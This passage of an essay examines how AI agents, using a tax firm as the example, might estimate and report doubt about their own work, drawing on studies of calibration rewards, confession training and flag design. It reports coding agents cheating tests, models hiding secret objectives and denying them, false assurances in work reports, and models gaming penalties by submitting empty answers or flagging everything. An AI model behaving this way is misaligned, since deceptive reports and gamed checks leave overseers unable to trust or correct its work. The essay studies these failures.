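The researchers then took the clues away and tested the model on hotel bookings and loans. It was right only about 84% of the time, even though it had trained on both. It still followed the method and did the sums correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, which was usually between 75% and 85% and generally too high.

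Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. When an error is 50 times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate unless its work is at least 98% likely to be correct, so any accuracy figure between 75% and 85% leads to the same decision. When an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters a great deal. In that case, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

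So the training taught the model how to use the odds but not how to find them, though a deployer can sometimes supply them. In the earlier example, 300 of the tax firm's unflagged returns included foreign income or payments from relatives, and 15 of those were wrong. If the firm gave its agent that 5% error rate, a model trained this way would calculate that leaving such a return unread costs $100 on average, and would flag it. For the other 594 returns, the average cost is about $17, less than the price of a check, so the model would not flag them.

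The weakness is that the agent would flag all 300 returns to find 15 errors. To do better, it needs some idea of which returns it got wrong.

### Rewarding calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to train that ability directly. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus (*q* − result)².

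The first part rewards correct answers and the second is the Brier score. Both parts are necessary. A model rewarded for calibration alone can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allow this.

The combined reward gives a model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. A model that states its true confidence *p* receives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average, while a deliberate mistake scores 0.

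The trick would work again under some other proper scoring rules. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalties. Under it, the 50% answer would earn about −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from more than one paragraph. They often removed one or both of the needed paragraphs so that low confidence would be justified. They compared the result with the same model trained only to be correct. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

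| | Trained only to be correct | Trained with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error on six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, other sets | 50% | 68% |

The last row matters most to a firm deciding what to read first. At 50%, the model's confidence is no guide, and 68% is a clear improvement, better than the coding agents did on their finished work. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers just told the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

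But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions means the model's confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. The tax firm's threshold is 99%, so an agent with errors of that size couldn't apply it. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

This kind of training needs known correct answers, which is a serious problem for tax. Someone has to know whether the payment from the client's brother was wages. A provider could use past returns that accountants have corrected, but any error the accountants missed would count as a correct answer. Training would then reward the model for being confident about the mistakes that people overlook.

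### Asking for a confession

An AI agent sometimes has all the information it needs to report a problem. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which coding agents cheated to pass a test. In 454 of them (97%), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Models varied widely in what they then told the user.

OpenAI has tried to get this information by training models to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes a rival method, briefly describes this work second-hand. The model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. If admitting a shortcut took away the reward the model had earned by taking it, training would teach the model not to admit shortcuts. According to this account, the confessions seldom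 missed misbehaviour.

*Split Personality Training* objects that OpenAI's method trains the same model that does the work, which could in theory make the work worse. It instead trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to report honestly, and keeps it switched off until the work is finished.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that a small amount of training in admitting minor mistakes can have a large effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples made from 385 school-level questions they had written. Each question appeared once with a true answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

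The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret instruction. In one, it had to arrange travel for visitors to a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, which cost far more, and hide that it was doing so. When they questioned the original model afterwards, it always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't.

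These results are impressive, but the trained model confessed only when asked, rather than flagging its own work. It still carried out its secret instructions about as often as before training. Those instructions were also in its context, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can report an error it hasn't noticed.

The tax firm could still copy how Li and colleagues questioned the model. They got more information from it when they began with a multiple-choice question than with an open one, which is another reason to ask the agent fixed questions about every return.

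Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model used for comparison produced a detailed, sinister confession that matched none of the behaviours the researchers had planted in other models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built an adapter that detected all seven hidden behaviours they tested. An earlier method missed some of them and consistently described the wrong behaviour instead. A deployer should therefore check the log after a confession rather than rely on the confession alone.

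### What developers say they want

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for AI agents in September 2025. An agent should stay within the actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. The foreman who secretly paid a fifty per cent premium for another crew would probably have broken the first principle.

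The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also asked the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further update in October on human intent and oversight. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects in the real world. The tax agent still has to judge whether the nature of the brother's payment is a detail it can fill in or an assumption it should ask about.

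Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that guides Anthropic's training of Claude, generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They want Claude to be frank and useful, and reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They also worry that a model required to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A tax agent required to attach a warning to every return might draw the same conclusion.

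These documents state a provider's intentions, which rewards in training can undermine. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. An ordinary model's rate of cheating on one test rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first been trained in good character also learned to cheat at coding, and mixing questions about their principles into about a quarter of each training step didn't help. On text-only tasks, however, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the ordinary one. A deployer can learn the provider's aims from a behaviour document, but needs tests to find out whether the model meets them.

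### What a flag should contain

A flag that contains only "please review" leaves the accountant to start over. A useful flag includes six pieces of information. Suppose the client's employer has the family's surname in its name, so the tax agent suspects that the brother owns it.

| The flag should state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent checked | The bank statement shows $6,000 from the client's brother in March. The client's notes call it a gift. |
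| What it didn't check | No document in the file says who owns the client's employer. |
| Why it has doubts | The employer's name includes the family surname. If the brother owns the business, the payment may be wages. |
| What is at stake | The return may leave out $6,000 of income, which could mean more tax and a penalty. |
| Who must decide | The client can say who owns the business. An accountant must then decide how to treat the payment. |
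| Whether work has paused | The return is on hold. It is due in 12 days. |

Each line would have helped someone in the earlier cases. In *Brinks*, nobody could tell whether the accountants had considered the bonuses, and the first two lines would have settled that. Bankman-Fried's lawyers lacked facts about where the money came from, and the second line shows the reader which facts are missing. The last line would have helped Robert Boyle, who didn't know that the deadline for filing his return was approaching. It also keeps an accountant from wrongly assuming that the agent has filed the return or that it is waiting.

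*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends something similar for reports of finished work. A claim should state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. In one case, an agent tested a software plugin in isolation, using an imitation of the program it was meant to work with, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin froze as soon as the user tried it. A faithful report would have said that the plugin had started in isolation but that nobody had tried it in the real program.

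A good flag also creates a legal risk for the deployer. Once an accountant has received the flag about the brother, the firm can't plausibly claim it had no reason to suspect a problem. If it files the return anyway and the payment was wages, it may be in a worse position than if the agent had raised no flag. The flag helps the firm only if someone deals with it, so the firm should record who handled it and what they decided.

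### A statement for every return?

The firm could also require the agent to comment on every return, including the ones it thinks are correct. Even when the agent raised no flag, the firm could then tell whether it had considered the brother's payment, because the agent would have to say how it had treated the payment and why.

The firm has a legal reason to favor this, since a written conclusion removes the objection in *Brinks* that silence communicates nothing, but the other objections remain.

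Another practical reason is that software can check whether a statement is false by comparing it with the log, which it can't do with silence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* presents a detector that does this. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of real reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A simpler prompt asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims caught only 60%.

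One objection is that the statements will become boilerplate. If the agent writes "all income reviewed and correctly classified" on all 1,000 returns, the firm can't use that sentence to tell which returns are wrong. It could even do harm if a tired accountant mistakes it for evidence of a check.

Coding agents already write false assurances. The same researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%). In *AgentSWE*, six final reports on newly built AI agents contained unsupported claims, and four of the six included assurances about code that had never run in its final form. A tax agent could similarly check a return, change a figure and then report the earlier check as though it covered the new version.

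On balance, the firm should require the statements but design the form so that careless answers are easy to catch. "One payment from a relative, $6,000, treated as a gift on the basis of the client's notes; owner of employer not established" is a good entry because someone can check whether each part is true, while "Reviewed for gifts" is a poor one. The accountants needn't read all 1,000 statements. Software can compare the statements with the log and pick out the returns where a fact is "not established", and accountants can refer to the statements when they read their random sample of returns.

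Even a good statement from the agent shouldn't settle whether the return is ready. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes that an agent's report should only move a task to "awaiting a verdict", and that the task should be marked complete on the basis of independent evidence.

### Too many flags

Penalizing bad work during training can teach a model to submit empty answers. *hacktrace* (2026) trained a coding model with a penalty based on a self-report signal of cheating, and the share of empty answers rose from 41% to 90% during training. The researchers think the penalty may also have fallen on honest code, heavily enough to outweigh the reward for solving the problem, so the model was better off writing nothing. Honest solutions did not decline when the researchers refitted the signal on a more complete set of labels.

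For the tax agent, the equivalent is to flag every return. The penalty in the scoring example guards against this because a model that says "I don't know" gives up the point it could have earned. A trainer who gives an extra reward for flags weakens that protection. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) suggests rewarding honest reports that a task can't be done, while checking a sample of them so that a model doesn't benefit from false reports.

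Vagueness is a less visible form of the same problem, since an agent can avoid false claims by making hardly any. In one of the coding cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places when it had missed one of them. An honest correction would list the six places it had labelled and identify the one it had missed, whereas "some labels may need review" would be safe but nearly useless. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests testing for this by giving a grader three reports on identical work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. The grader should give the work the same mark each time and the accurate report the best mark for honesty.

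Its researchers also warn against using an imperfect detector as the reward in training, because a model may learn to write claims that the detector misses. A provider that trains a model with one detector should therefore test it with another.

### Who decides what an error costs?

All these methods require a measure of how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but that a test can't do this because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, and training models to follow whatever threshold they are given. The provider then doesn't have to guess how much a wrong tax return costs.

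That leaves the decision to the deployer, who knows more about the costs but may ignore those that clients bear. If the tax firm ignored those costs and set the threshold at 96% instead of 99%, even a perfectly trained agent would apply that threshold, and the lack of a flag would mean only that the firm accepted the risk.

A professional body could set a minimum cost for errors in each kind of return, or a provider could impose a minimum on deployers, though the provider has its own reason to prefer fewer flags. At the least, the firm should record the figure it used and whose losses it included. If a client later sues, a court can then see how the firm weighed the client's interests. That possibility should make the firm think harder before choosing a low figure.

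### Should an agent flag work it is sure about?

Some work needs human review however likely it is to be right. A lawyer must read the citations in a court filing even if an AI agent is 99.9% sure of them, but no scoring rule based on probability would lead the agent to flag them. Fixed procedures should cover such work, but they can miss a task that changes along the way. Suppose a law firm's AI agent is drafting an internal memo that doesn't require a full check, and learns from an email that a colleague plans to paste the memo into a brief. The agent may be the only one to notice, so it should flag the memo even though it has no doubts about the content.

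One objection to listing categories of work to flag is that a long list would produce the defensive habits that Askell and Carlsmith worry about. An agent that flagged everything with a legal aspect would flag every tax return. But Askell and Carlsmith also accept that firm rules make sense where errors are very serious or individual judgement isn't reliable enough, and a short list can meet that test. Jarmak would likewise give agents more freedom one class of action at a time, and would permanently keep some requirement for human approval. A good record in one class wouldn't count towards freedom in another, so years of reporting bank interest accurately wouldn't allow the tax agent to decide on its own how to treat payments from relatives.

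The agent should list these flags separately from its doubts. At present, more than half of the tax agent's flagged returns (60 of 106) contain errors. Suppose the firm also required a flag on 200 other returns because of their category, and only two of those were wrong. In a single list of 306 returns, about one in five would contain an error, and accountants might start to skim. With two lists, "I doubt this" and "a person must approve this", accountants would know which returns the agent thinks are probably wrong and which need their judgement even if the agent is right.
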